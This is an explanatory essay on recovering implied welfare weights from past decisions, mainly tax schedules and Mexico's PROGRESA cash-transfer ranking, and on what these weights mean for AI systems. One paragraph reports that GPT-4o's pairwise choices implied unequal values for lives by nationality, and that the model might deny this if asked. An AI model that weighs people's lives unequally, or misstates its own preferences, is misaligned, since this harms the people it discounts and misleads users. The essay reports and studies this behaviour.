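# Inferring how AI should weigh people's interests from institutions' past decisions

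## Welfare weights and how a decision can reveal them

A welfare weight is how much one unit of benefit to a person or group counts, relative to others, when someone ranks options that affect many people. Economists use these weights to judge taxes and public programmes, where almost every change leaves some people better off and others worse off. AI systems now need such weights too, because they help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a useful answer. One proposal is to infer the weights from decisions that governments, charities and other institutions have already made.

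Weights belong to a social welfare function, a rule that combines the well-being of all affected people into one score and ranks the options by that score. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, give a small example with two people. One option brings them utilities of 3 and 0 (a utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person), and another brings them 1 and 1. A rule that adds up utilities picks the first option, 3 against 2. A rule that looks only at the worse-off person picks the second, 1 against 0. A weighted sum can go either way:

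$$S = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of person $i$ and $w_i$ is that person's weight. With equal weights, the option (3, 0) wins, but (1, 1) wins if the second person's weight is more than twice the first's.

Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ranking of options unchanged. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2013) therefore defines its weights only up to a multiplicative constant. In that paper, a person's weight is the value that society puts on one more dollar of consumption for that person. The choice of unit changes what a weight means. Someone who cares equally about everybody's well-being will still put a higher weight on a dollar for a poor person, because the dollar does a poor person more good. If the unit is a year of healthy life, that reason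 for unequal weights mostly disappears, and an unequal weight comes closer to a judgement that some people's lives count more than others'.

### Reading a weight from a choice

Revealed preference means inferring what an agent values from what it chose among the options it had. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in 1938 for studying shoppers, because economists could observe their purchases but not measure their utility. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes the standard case, in which a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, and economists conclude that she prefers the bundle she bought. The same reasoning applies to organisations. An early example is Daniel McFadden's *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, a study of how a state highway division chose freeway routes.

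Suppose a clinic has one dose of a medicine and two patients. Patient A would gain 2 years of healthy life from it and patient B would gain 5. The clinic treats A. If the clinic was choosing the option with the highest weighted sum, then A's 2 years multiplied by A's weight came to at least as much as B's 5 years multiplied by B's weight:

$$2w_A \ge 5w_B, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{w_A}{w_B} \ge 2.5$$

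Some months later the clinic again has a single dose. A would gain another 2 years from it, but B's condition has changed and B would now gain 7. This time the clinic refuses A and treats B:

$$7w_B \ge 2w_A, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{w_A}{w_B} \le 3.5$$

Together, the decisions put the ratio between 2.5 and 3.5. Any figure in that range is an implied weight for A relative to B, meaning a welfare weight that would make the observed decisions the best ones available, whether or not anyone at the clinic held it. Another decision, on a day when B stood to gain 6 years, would halve the range by showing whether the ratio is above or below 3. More decisions do not always help, because they can conflict with earlier ones. If the clinic had also treated A when B stood to gain 8 years, the ratio would have to be at least 4, and no single weight would fit all the decisions.

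A decision can put someone first without giving them a higher weight, because they may benefit more. If A had stood to gain 6 years and B 5, treating A would have been compatible with equal weights, and even with a weight on A slightly below B's. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) bases its method on this distinction. It defines the worth of a policy as the sum, over households, of weight times utility. It first estimates how much each household benefits, then looks for the weights that would best reproduce the order in which the policy served people. A rule that puts poor households first could come from a higher weight on the poor, from equal weights if the poor benefit more, or from a higher weight on the rich if the poor benefit much more. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the benefits as well as the order.

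The clinic's range depends on several assumptions made in the story. We need to know how many years the clinic expected each patient to gain when it chose. A doctor who wrongly believed that B would gain only 2 years could have treated A without any favouritism. We also need to know which options the clinic really had. If B could not reach the clinic that day, we learn nothing about B's weight from the decision to treat A. We must also assume that the clinic chose the best option by its own weights, though an actual clinic might work through a waiting list or toss a coin. Finally, to combine the decisions into one range, we must assume that the weights did not change in the months between them.

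Economists and computer scientists state these assumptions openly and relax them where they can. Pardeshi and colleagues motivate their work with the example of the American health officials who closed and reopened schools, restaurants and gyms during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools helped medically vulnerable people but did considerable harm to students and parents. Asking which social welfare function the officials had in mind requires assuming that they were acting in the public interest and at least roughly maximising something. Björkegren and colleagues allow for some inconsistency by adding a random error to each household's place in the ranking. An occasional odd decision then shifts the estimate a little, but the model can still explain the record as a whole.

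### Weights that nobody set

An AI system can apply welfare weights that nobody chose. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, imagine a school with money to help some of its students through an exam that they need in order to graduate. The school trains a model on past students to predict who will benefit from the help, and uses the predictions to decide which new students to admit. Training the model to maximise accuracy amounts to maximising a social welfare function in which each person has a utility of one for a correct prediction and zero for a wrong one, and everybody has the same weight. Another school might give double weight to a success for a student with few other chances, so a school that uses the standard training objective has also taken a position on how to weight its students.

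Language models have also been tested as allocators in simulation. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models distribute tasks among 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Receiving more tasks counted as greater welfare, as more work might for a person. Giving more tasks to the ablest recipients raised output per unit of cost, while spreading them out raised equality, scored from 0 to 1. Random allocation scored 0.82 for equality, and the 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favour total output by default. That conclusion is a little hasty, because the models gave up a lot of equality without gaining much output. None reached an efficiency score of 70, while a simple rule of choosing among the most productive recipients reached 122. Welfare weights inferred from the choices of such poor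 optimisers are hard to trust.

An AI system that only gives advice or answers questions also ranks outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, fitted curves relating the number of lives at stake to utility, and calculated how many lives in one group each model's choices treated as equal to one life in another. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. The same model might deny preferring one nationality to another if a user asked outright. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues gave five models pairwise choices within ordinary writing tasks, such as a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of categories held up, but changing the task shifted the exchange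 rates between outcomes by a median factor of 2.47. A model's implied weights can therefore differ from one setting to another, with no single set that holds across all of them.

Training on human feedback also introduces weights, but less visibly. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. From these comparisons they fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, and they then tune the language model towards responses that score well. Where people disagree, the single score settles the disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, in the idealised case of unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each response any score, the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.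 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds that this rule favours broadly acceptable responses over those that some people love and others hate. Using a single score is usually justified by assuming that people who disagree are making noisy guesses at one shared truth. If they want different things, fitting the score is more like counting their votes.

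A comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families. When the company asks whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, most prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The arithmetic from the clinic example applies here. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users are high-income and that each gains 1 unit from seeing something else, while each of the other 20 loses 20 units by missing the grant. (The unit values are invented.) The gains total 80 units and the losses 400. Leaving out the grant is the best option only if a unit of benefit to a high-income student counts at least five times as much as a unit to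 a low-income student, a ratio that nobody at the company chose and that probably nobody there would defend.

### Where weights can come from

A developer who cares only about what a system's operator wants can largely ignore welfare weights. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call that aim direct alignment. They contrast it with social alignment, in which a system's goals take account of everyone it affects, and they use social welfare functions as the ideal benchmark for social alignment. Anyone who wants to calculate with such a function needs a source for its weights.

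Rosenfeld and Xu point out that even the obvious option, counting everyone equally, is a choice of weights, and it is ambiguous, because weighting each dollar equally would favour different people than weighting each healthy year or each correct prediction equally.

Philosophical argument is an older source of welfare weights. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived from a few ethical postulates that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much one knows about the people concerned. Saez and Stantcheva show that theories of justice can specify the weights more fully. Equality of opportunity puts the weight on people from disadvantaged backgrounds, and poverty relief puts it on people below the poverty line. These weights are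 quite definite, but only for someone who has chosen a theory.

Researchers can also ask people how they weigh others' interests, through surveys, experiments or votes. In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) ran experiments with about 4,000 Americans. Some of them chose between pairs of recipients whose incomes they knew, with real money at stake. On average, participants gave a recipient with twice another's income 0.66 times as much weight. About 65 percent of participants gave more weight to poorer recipients. Republicans and people with above-median incomes favoured the poor less strongly than others did. Anyone who combines such answers into one set of weights must decide how to merge them, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

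Past decisions are the remaining source of welfare weights. Hendren (2020), for instance, estimated the weights that would make the existing American tax schedule the best one available. Researchers are interested in past decisions because institutions seldom publish the weights behind a policy, but they leave records of many choices in which money and lives were at stake. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest using these records to understand a policymaker's priorities and to imitate a successful policymaker in new dilemmas. Imitation is more contentious because the records reflect lobbying, error and prejudice as well as considered judgement.

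Much of the dispute concerns three questions that are easy to confuse: what an institution acts as if it values, what its members value, and how interests ought to be weighed. The clinic's ratio of 2.5 to 3.5 describes how the clinic acts. Its doctors might all believe in equal treatment and have followed a booking rule that happened to favour A. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) criticises the view, common among economists, that a person's preferences are just the ranking implied by their choices. The gap between choices and values is likely to be even larger in an organisation with many members. Capozza and Srinivasan found that the American public's weights favoured the poor 3 to 6 times as strongly as the weights implied by the country's tax schedule. Even if every doctor in the clinic sincerely believed that a healthy year for A is worth three for B, further records of the clinic's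 decisions could not show whether that belief was justified.

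## Recovering weights from a tax schedule

When a government sets an income tax schedule, it decides how much money people at each income level keep. Economists can infer welfare weights from that schedule by assuming it is the best one available and solving for the weights that would make it so. This inverse-optimum method reverses the usual theory of optimal taxation, which starts from the weights and works out the schedule. Christiansen and Jansen applied the idea to Norway's indirect taxes in 1978, and most later studies cover income taxes and benefits.

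The clinic's decisions left a range of possible ratios because it could only treat one patient or the other. A government can raise or lower the tax at any income by a small amount. If its schedule is the best available, neither change would help, so the range narrows to a single figure for each income. To find that figure, economists calculate how much a small tax cut would cost.

### The cost of a one-dollar tax cut

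Suppose that a government cuts the yearly tax bill by one dollar for each of the 1,000 people who earn about $20,000. If nobody changed their behaviour, this would cost $1,000. But a few people who earn slightly more may cut their hours, because earning less has become a little more attractive, and a few who earn slightly less may work more. Suppose that these changes reduce tax revenue by a further $150 on balance. The government has then spent $1.15 for every dollar that the group received. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, writes this total cost as

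$$g = 1 + FE$$

where $FE$, the fiscal externality, is the revenue lost through changes in behaviour for each dollar of tax cut. It can be negative. If a similar cut for 1,000 people on $500,000 led them to earn more and pay an extra $350 in tax, $g$ for that group would be 0.65.

Saez and Stantcheva call a tax system optimal if no small reform that leaves the budget balance unchanged can increase the weighted sum of people's gains and losses. In the example, raising the lower group's taxes by one dollar brings in $1.15, which pays for $1.77 of tax cuts at the top (1.15 divided by 0.65). If a dollar counted equally for everyone, this swap would be an improvement, so the existing schedule could not be optimal. The opposite swap would be an improvement if a dollar for the lower group counted more than 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the top group. The ratio must be exactly 1.77 for neither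 swap to help. The weights must therefore be in the same proportion as the costs, and because only ratios matter, we can set each group's weight equal to its $g$.

This calculation includes the effect of people's changed hours on the government's budget but leaves out the effect on their own well-being. The envelope theorem justifies this omission. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and pays 40 percent of it in tax, so that one more hour brings her $18. If she has chosen her hours well, about $18 is just enough to make another hour worth the effort. If a tax change leads her to work that hour, she is therefore about as well off as before, but the government collects another $12. The approximation is very good for small reforms, because a tax cut one-tenth the size makes the neglected effect about one-hundredth the size.

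The theorem assumes that the worker knows her tax rate and has chosen her best available option. In its basic form, the method also assumes that taxes do not change wages. Hendren gives the example of employers who respond to a one-dollar tax cut by lowering wages by 50 cents, in which case workers would value the cut at only 50 cents.

If taxes had no effect on behaviour, $g$ would be 1 at every income. A government could then move money from rich to poor without losing any of it, so a government that left incomes unequal would be acting as if a dollar counted the same for everyone. This method produces unequal weights only because redistribution loses money, and the amount lost determines how unequal they are.

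### The weight on top incomes

The calculation is simplest for the highest earners, who all face a single marginal tax rate $t$ on what they earn above some threshold $z^*$. Let $\bar z$ be their average income. Economists describe the upper tail of the income distribution with the number

$$a = \frac{\bar z}{\bar z - z^*}$$

If the average income above the threshold is twice the threshold, $a$ is 2. A lower $a$ means a thicker tail, with more income far above the threshold. At the very top, incomes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, so $a$ barely changes with the threshold.

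Now suppose that the government lowers the top rate by a small amount $dt$. On average, each top earner saves $(\bar z - z^*)\,dt$, and this is the direct cost. The share that they keep of an extra dollar was $1-t$, so it has risen by the proportion $dt/(1-t)$. The elasticity of taxable income, $e$, is the percentage change in reported income when that share rises by one percent. Reported income therefore grows by $e\bar z\,dt/(1-t)$, and the government collects a fraction $t$ of the growth. Subtracting this revenue from the direct cost and dividing by the direct cost gives the weight:

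$$g = 1 - \frac{t\,e\,\bar z/(1-t)}{\bar z - z^*} = 1 - a\,e\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The formula leaves out people who start or stop working because of the tax, and people who work less because a tax cut has made them richer. Hendren's general version has a separate term for each response.

Suppose the tax rate is 40 percent, the threshold is $500,000 and the average income above it is $1 million, so that $a$ is 2. A cut of one percentage point saves each top earner $5,000 on average. They then keep 61 cents of each dollar above the threshold instead of 60, an increase of 1.67 percent.

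| Elasticity | Extra income reported | Extra tax collected | Net cost of the $5,000 cut | Weight $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,667 | $667 | $4,333 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | $13,333 | $5,333 | −$333 | −0.07 |

The tax schedule is the same in every row. Two economists who disagree only about how strongly rich people respond to taxes will attribute quite different values to the same government. This happens even within the range Hendren considers. He uses 0.3 as his main figure for that response and also tries 0.1 and 0.5. The weight in this example is 0.87 at 0.1 and 0.33 at 0.5.

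### Negative weights

With an elasticity of 0.8, the tax cut gives each top earner $5,000 and leaves the government with another $333 to spend on somebody else. That is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. In this example, the cut is a Pareto improvement whenever the elasticity is above 0.75, the elasticity at which $g$ reaches zero.

Taken literally, a weight of −0.07 means that the schedule is optimal only for a society that considers it slightly harmful for a rich person to have an extra dollar. Some voters may think so, but it seems more likely that the schedule is a mistake by the standards of anyone who wants people to be better off, that the economist has the wrong elasticity, or that the government assumed a different one. In any of these three cases, the negative weight is a poor guide to how much rich people should count.

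Economists do use the sign of the implied weights, though, to test whether a tax system leaves room for a Pareto improvement, a reform that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen (2023), in *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit*, proved that a small reform of this kind exists if and only if some implied weights are negative. Their version of the test starts by raising the marginal rate in one narrow income bracket, so that everybody above the bracket pays a dollar more. Let $R$ be the extra revenue per person in the whole population. If $R$ is negative, the rate is so high that cutting it would raise money. If $R$ is above 1, the government could refund more than a dollar to everyone, including the people who paid the extra dollar.

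A tax schedule can also fail in a less obvious way, if $R$ is larger for a high bracket than for a lower one. The government could then cut the rate in the lower bracket and raise it by the same amount in the higher one. People with incomes between the two would pay less, people above both would pay what they paid before, and revenue would rise. As with the one-dollar tax cut, the group that gains has a $g$ below zero. Bierbrauer and colleagues also proved that if no small reform of one or two brackets is a Pareto improvement, then neither is any more complicated small reform.

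They applied the test to the American tax and benefit system just before 1975, when Congress introduced the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy to the earnings of poor families with children. The old system failed the test for single parents. The 1975 reform lowered marginal rates by ten percentage points on incomes up to $4,000 and raised them by ten points between $4,000 and $8,000. This was the right kind of change, but under plausible elasticities it was not a Pareto improvement, because it covered too narrow a range of incomes. The best reform of this kind would have reached incomes of about $10,250. The system for single people without children had negligible inefficiencies, so a country's tax rules can pass the test for one kind of household and fail it for another.

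### Estimates for the United States

Hendren estimated $g$ across the whole American income distribution. He took the marginal tax rates and the shape of the distribution from every federal income tax return for 2012, and the elasticities from other people's research. For recipients of the Earned Income Tax Credit, he used an elasticity of 0.31 at incomes where the credit grows with earnings and 0.14 where it shrinks. For everyone else, he used 0.3. He also added 9 percent to the cost of tax cuts for groups eligible for the credit, because a larger credit leads more people to take jobs that let them claim it.

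The shape of the income distribution alone generally determines whether a weight is above or below 1, as long as people respond to taxes in the expected direction. A tax cut at one income attracts some people from higher incomes, who then pay less tax, and some from lower incomes, who then pay more. Up to about $43,000, roughly the 60th percentile, the cut loses more revenue from the first group than it gains from the second. Above that point, the reverse is true. The weights are therefore generally above 1 for poorer people and below 1 for richer people. How far they are from 1 depends on the elasticities.

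In Hendren's main estimate, the weights fell from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to about 0.65 at the top, the figures used in the one-dollar example. The tax schedule is therefore optimal if a dollar for the poorest counts about 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the richest. Assuming higher elasticities widened this gap, and assuming lower ones narrowed it. Every weight stayed positive under all three assumptions, so Hendren found no Pareto improvement from changing the income tax alone.

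The weights rose again within the top 1 percent, as if Americans cared more about a dollar for the very rich than about one for the upper middle class. The rise was statistically clear, because it came from a change in the shape of the income distribution that is easy to see in millions of tax returns. But it depended on the assumption that the top 1 percent respond to taxes exactly as much as the people just below them, which is a reason not to read too much into the curve. Hendren shows that if the top 1 percent's elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the weights would fall steadily with income.

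### Weights as prices

Hendren mainly uses $g$ as a price, the amount it costs the government to give one more dollar to people at a certain income. That price can be informative even if nobody approves of the tax schedule.

Suppose that a public project would benefit poor people by $1 and cost rich people $1.50. Added up without weights, it loses 50 cents. But weighting each amount by its price gives

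$$1.15 \times 1 - 0.65 \times 1.50 = 0.175$$

which is positive. The government could build the project and then raise poor people's taxes by the $1 they have gained. This would bring in $1.15, enough to give the rich $1.77 in tax cuts and more than cover their loss of $1.50. With a slightly smaller tax rise, both groups would come out ahead. If the project cost the rich $2 instead, the weighted sum would be negative, and the government could help the poor more cheaply by changing the tax schedule. Whoever accepts that a Pareto improvement is good can accept both conclusions, whatever they think poor people deserve.

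The reasoning goes back to Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who around 1940 proposed judging a policy by whether the winners could compensate the losers. Economists usually apply their test by adding up dollars, as if compensation cost nothing to deliver. Hendren's weights include that cost. He used them to estimate how much richer American households would have become between 1979 and 2012 if the country had adjusted its taxes so that people at every income shared equally in the growth. Average household income rose by about $18,300 over that period, but the shared gain would have been about $15,000 after paying for the redistribution.

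In practice, the argument depends on someone making the compensating transfers, which Hendren notes politics may prevent. If the project goes ahead without a tax change, the rich are $1.50 worse off, and we cannot judge from the price of redistribution whether that is acceptable. Hendren also warns that the weights apply only to small changes, shift with the tax schedule, and may not suit other countries. Within those limits, an AI system that helps compare public projects could use the weights as prices without taking a view on whose interests matter more.

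### What people can do in response

Most estimates of this kind rest on a simple picture of behaviour, in which people adjust their earnings smoothly and the government taxes only income. Bergstrom and Dodds (2026), in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, extended the method to much messier settings. Their construction has three steps. By the envelope theorem, a small tax change affects a person's well-being by the size of the change multiplied by what a dollar is worth to that person. They then group people by what they choose, such as an income or an amount of savings, because the tax can depend only on those choices. Finally, they pick the weights at which the effect on welfare exactly offsets the effect on revenue:

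$$\phi(z) = \frac{\gamma(z)}{\bar u_c(z)}$$

Here $\gamma(z)$ is the effect on revenue of a small tax change for people who choose $z$, and it plays the same role as $g$. The denominator is the average gain in well-being those people get from an extra dollar.

Dividing a weight on dollars by that value turns it into a weight on well-being. Suppose a dollar does a poor person five times as much good as it does a rich person (the figure is invented). Hendren's ratio of 1.77 in favour of the poor then becomes a ratio of about 0.35. The same tax schedule therefore implies more weight on a poor person's dollar than on a rich person's, but much less weight on a poor person's well-being. Anyone who uses weights from tax data in a system that works with well-being has to make this conversion, which requires a judgement about what money is worth to people that the tax data do not contain.

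The construction also determines only an average weight for all the people who make the same choice. If a tax depends on income alone, and a disabled worker and a healthy one both earn $30,000, the schedule is compatible with a high weight on either of them, as long as the average is right. Under these weights, no small reform would improve the schedule, but a very different schedule might still be better. Bergstrom and Dodds advise against using the weights to judge large reforms, because many social welfare functions fit the same schedule but rank large reforms differently.

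To see how much the simple picture matters, they simulated the American income tax under several descriptions of behaviour. The baseline used a smoothed version of the schedule, and its weights were all positive and fell with income. A dollar for someone earning $250,000 counted about 0.45 times as much as a dollar divided equally among the whole population.

The real schedule is not smooth, because marginal rates jump at the edges of tax brackets and drop at the income where Social Security tax stops applying. Near that drop, some people are equally happy with two quite different incomes, and a tiny tax change can make them switch from one to the other. When Bergstrom and Dodds accounted for these switches, the weights near the drop became strongly negative and the schedule failed the Pareto test. When they then assumed that people could choose only between full-time work, part-time work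 and no work, the negative weights disappeared, and the weight at $250,000 was one and a half times what it had been with free choice of hours.

Letting taxes affect wages also changed the weights. If employers' demand for labour is not very flexible, a tax that makes high earners work less pushes up pay for everybody else. This gives a government another reason to tax high earners, so if it doesn't tax them more, it must be placing more weight on them. In one such simulation the weight at $250,000 rose from 0.45 to about 0.74. When the model instead included people's dislike of living in an unequal society, the weight reached about 0.57. Adding a property tax to the baseline produced negative weights for households with very expensive homes. The elasticity of taxable income was about 0.3 throughout, so economists who agree on it can still recover different weights.

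### Couples and single people in Germany

The choice of behavioural model matters a great deal for families, because two people may adjust their work together. Isaak and Jessen (2024), in *Normative Judgments Implicit in the Tax System*, estimated the weights implied by Germany's 2019 taxes and benefits with a simulation instead of a formula. They used survey data on 16,698 households and a statistical model in which each adult with flexible hours chooses to work 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 45 hours a week. They divided single people and couples, each with or without children, into ten income groups per household type. For each of the 40 groups, they simulated raising disposable income by 100 euros a year and calculated the cost to the government after everybody had adjusted their hours. A group's weight is this total cost divided by the direct cost, which is the cost before anyone adjusts their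 hours.

For all households together, a euro for the poorest tenth counted almost three times as much as a euro for those in the middle. Isaak and Jessen's revised version, *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy* (2026), reports roughly the same ratio. Among single people without children, the weights dropped from 3 in the poorest tenth to 0.8 in the fourth, then rose slightly with income before falling again.

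Couples had higher weights than single people at low to middle incomes. At a net income of 20,000 euros, adjusted for household size, the weight was 1.1 for couples with children and 0.7 for lone parents. This is because a tax cut for couples at this level would lead some better-off couples to reduce their hours, often by having the second earner stop work, and the government would lose the tax they had been paying.

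Emmanuel Saez's widely used 2002 model largely rules out this response. It lets people move only to the next income group up or down, or into or out of work. It also assumes that extra money by itself does not make people work less, which forces the average weight to be the same for every type of household. Isaak and Jessen's simulation drops both restrictions. They ran both methods on the same sample, and for childless couples earning about 38,500 euros before tax, the older model gave a weight of 0.33 and the simulation gave 1.21. The older model's figure implies that the German state gives these couples little weight, while the simulation's implies that it gives them more than the average household.

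It is unclear whether the higher weight on couples reflects German values. Isaak and Jessen suggest that society may value a euro more when two people share it, because a couple can split the cost of things like a kitchen or a heating bill. The weight may also reflect the German practice of taxing married couples on their joint income, which makes tax cuts for them expensive and might be a reason for reform. Or the model may leave something out, such as the effect of taxes on whether people form couples. The joint-taxation explanation seems at least as plausible as the first, and it involves no special concern for couples.

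### Schedules that no weights can explain

Sometimes no set of weights fits a tax system. Bergstrom and Dodds prove this for a model in which people differ only in their earning ability, while the government taxes both their earnings and their savings. Each tax has its own set of weights under which no small change to that tax is worth making. The two sets usually differ, so under either of them some small reform is still worth making. The clinic had the same problem in the case where it treated A even though B stood to gain 8 years. Allowing negative weights does not help, so even a government that wanted to make some people worse off could not justify such a system.

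A similar conflict can arise with a single tax. If someone is equally happy at two incomes that nobody else chooses, justifying the tax at the lower income may require a different weight for this person than justifying it at the higher income.

These failures are most likely in models where people differ in very few ways. Real people also differ in health, patience and taste for work, which leaves more weights to adjust, so some set of weights usually fits the schedule. Bergstrom and Dodds describe the main condition for such a fit as relatively mild. This makes it easier to calculate weights, but it limits what their existence can prove, because a tax schedule that rival lobbies had pieced together over decades would probably have implied weights too.

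## Recovering weights from who receives a programme

An income tax schedule gives one weight for each income, because the tax usually depends on little else. An aid programme can also select people by family size, schooling or ethnicity, and it can improve their health as well as their finances. Economists can therefore use records of who receives aid to infer weights on groups that a tax schedule treats alike, if they know how much each group gains.

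Björkegren and colleagues recovered such weights from PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor rural families. PROGRESA put indigenous households well ahead of other households with the same income, size and schooling. Indigenous households also gained more from the cash, which might be enough to explain their priority without favouritism.

### How PROGRESA ranked families

The Mexican government introduced PROGRESA (short for the Spanish for Education, Health and Nutrition Program) in 1997. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, and required families to attend school or see a doctor regularly. Roughly 99 percent of enrolled households met these conditions.

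The programme first selected poor villages and then ranked the households in them by a poverty score. To build the score, officials classified each household as poor or not poor by its income per person, then used a statistical formula to predict that classification from characteristics such as housing materials, occupation, household structure and indigenous language. Reviews of the list at village meetings changed the classification of a few households. No one had to decide how much a family's well-being should count, so any weights behind the score are only implied.

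The roll-out was also an experiment. *Mexico, Evaluation of PROGRESA* describes how the International Food Policy Research Institute evaluated the programme with repeated surveys of 24,000 households in 506 villages. Administrators chose 320 of these villages at random to join in the summer of 1998, and the other 186 had to wait until 2000. Because chance determined which villages joined first, comparing families in the two groups in November 1999 shows the effect of the payments.

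### Estimating what each household gained

Björkegren and colleagues looked at three outcomes: consumption per person, sick days among children aged 5 or under, and missed school days among children aged 6 to 16. They used only families with children in both age groups, which left 7,767 households in the ranking. They measured consumption in logarithms, so a 10 percent gain counts the same whatever a family's starting consumption. A difference of 0.10 log points is about 10 percent, but this approximation is less accurate for larger differences.

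On average, the payments raised consumption by 0.149 log points, or about 16 percent. They reduced sick days by 0.165 per child per month and had almost no effect on school attendance.

Recovering weights requires an estimate of the treatment effect for each household, and these effects differed between households. Björkegren and colleagues ran a regression in which the effect of the payments could vary with household characteristics. In essence, it compares indigenous families in early villages with indigenous families in late villages, and does the same for other kinds of family. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), an earlier draft of the study, used a similar regression and found that the effect on consumption was 0.146 log points larger for indigenous households, with a standard error of 0.027. This extra gain was about as large as the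 average household's whole gain.

The final study estimated these effects from 6,784 households that were potentially eligible for the payments, then projected the effects onto the other households in the ranking. That works if ineligible households would have responded like eligible ones with similar characteristics. Leaving the ineligible households out of the ranking gave similar results.

### Fitting weights to the ranking

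The second stage looks for the weights that best explain the order of the households. Björkegren and colleagues write the contribution to social welfare from paying household $i$ as

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\left(\sum_j \beta_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + \alpha\right)$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the estimated effect of the payment on outcome $j$ for that household, and $\beta_j$ is the value of that outcome implied by the policy. The constant $\alpha$ is the value of making the payment at all, whatever its measured effects, and is set to 1 so that every other value is relative to it. The welfare weight $w(x_i)$ depends on the household's income and size, and on the age, schooling and indigenous status of its head. Each characteristic multiplies the weight by some factor. The results below are the logarithms of those factors, so a positive number means that the characteristic raises the weight.

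Suppose that the payment would raise one family's consumption by 0.10 log points and another's by 0.25 (both gains are invented). With the study's estimate of 6.07 for the value of consumption, the totals in brackets are 1.61 and 2.52. If the second family has a welfare weight of 0.84, its contribution falls to 2.12, but it still ranks first.

To fit the weights, Björkegren and colleagues treat the ranking as a series of choices. The household at the top was chosen over all the others. Once we remove it, the next household was chosen over everyone who remains, and so on down the list. At each step, the model gives household $i$ this probability of coming next:

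$$P_i = \frac{e^{\Delta S_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{\Delta S_k}}$$

The sum covers every household not yet ranked. Take three households whose payments would contribute 2, 1 and 0. The first has a 67 percent chance of being ranked first, and the second then has a 73 percent chance of being ranked above the third. Multiplying these gives a 49 percent chance that the households are ranked from largest contribution to smallest. The reverse order has a 2 percent chance.

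A computer repeats this calculation for the whole list of 7,767 households and searches for the values of $w$ and $\beta$ that make the actual order most probable. To get confidence intervals, Björkegren and colleagues reran both stages many times with random weights on the households in the data. The intervals therefore include the uncertainty about how much each household gained.

### The exclusion restriction

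Separating weights from gains requires an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some characteristic affects how much a household gains but not how much the policy values it. To see why, suppose that every characteristic could affect both. The estimated gains are themselves calculated from household characteristics, so we could define a new weight

$$w'(x_i) = w(x_i)\left(\sum_j \beta_j\,\Delta v_j(x_i) + \alpha\right)$$

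and then set every $\beta_j$ to zero. Each household would have exactly the same score as before. Under this second description, officials care nothing about results and simply favour certain families. Even unlimited data could not tell the two descriptions apart.

Björkegren and colleagues use the detailed make-up of households, such as the number of men aged 55 or over and the number of women aged 20 to 34, to separate a preference for indigenous households from a preference for larger gains. These details help to predict how much a family gains, but officials seem unlikely to value a child's well-being differently because of them. For example, two families might have the same income, size, schooling and ethnicity, but one has a grandfather at home and the other has a young aunt. If the family that gains more consumption tends to rank higher in such comparisons, the policy appears to value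 consumption gains. We can then estimate how much of indigenous households' priority is explained by the value placed on their larger gains, and how much is not.

Björkegren and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if officials care about something hard to measure, such as need, and the excluded characteristics are signs of it. We might then conclude that officials value extra food consumption when they really favour needy families. The danger seems real for PROGRESA, because officials used household structure in a score designed to predict poverty. A grandfather in the house might have raised a family's rank because he was a sign of poverty, and it might be a coincidence that such families also gained more.

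Anyone who rejects the exclusion restriction can still assume values for some of the parameters and estimate the others. We could assume equal welfare weights and work out which values on consumption, health and schooling would best justify the ranking. Or we could take the value of a healthy day from medical research and estimate the welfare weights. The estimates would depend on these assumptions, but the assumptions would at least be explicit.

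### The weights behind the ranking

The estimates for the 1999 poverty score were as follows, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking (log) | Implied welfare weight (log) |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 (0.581 to 0.634) | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) |
| Income (log) | −0.237 (−0.252 to −0.223) | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 (0.112 to 0.119) | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) |
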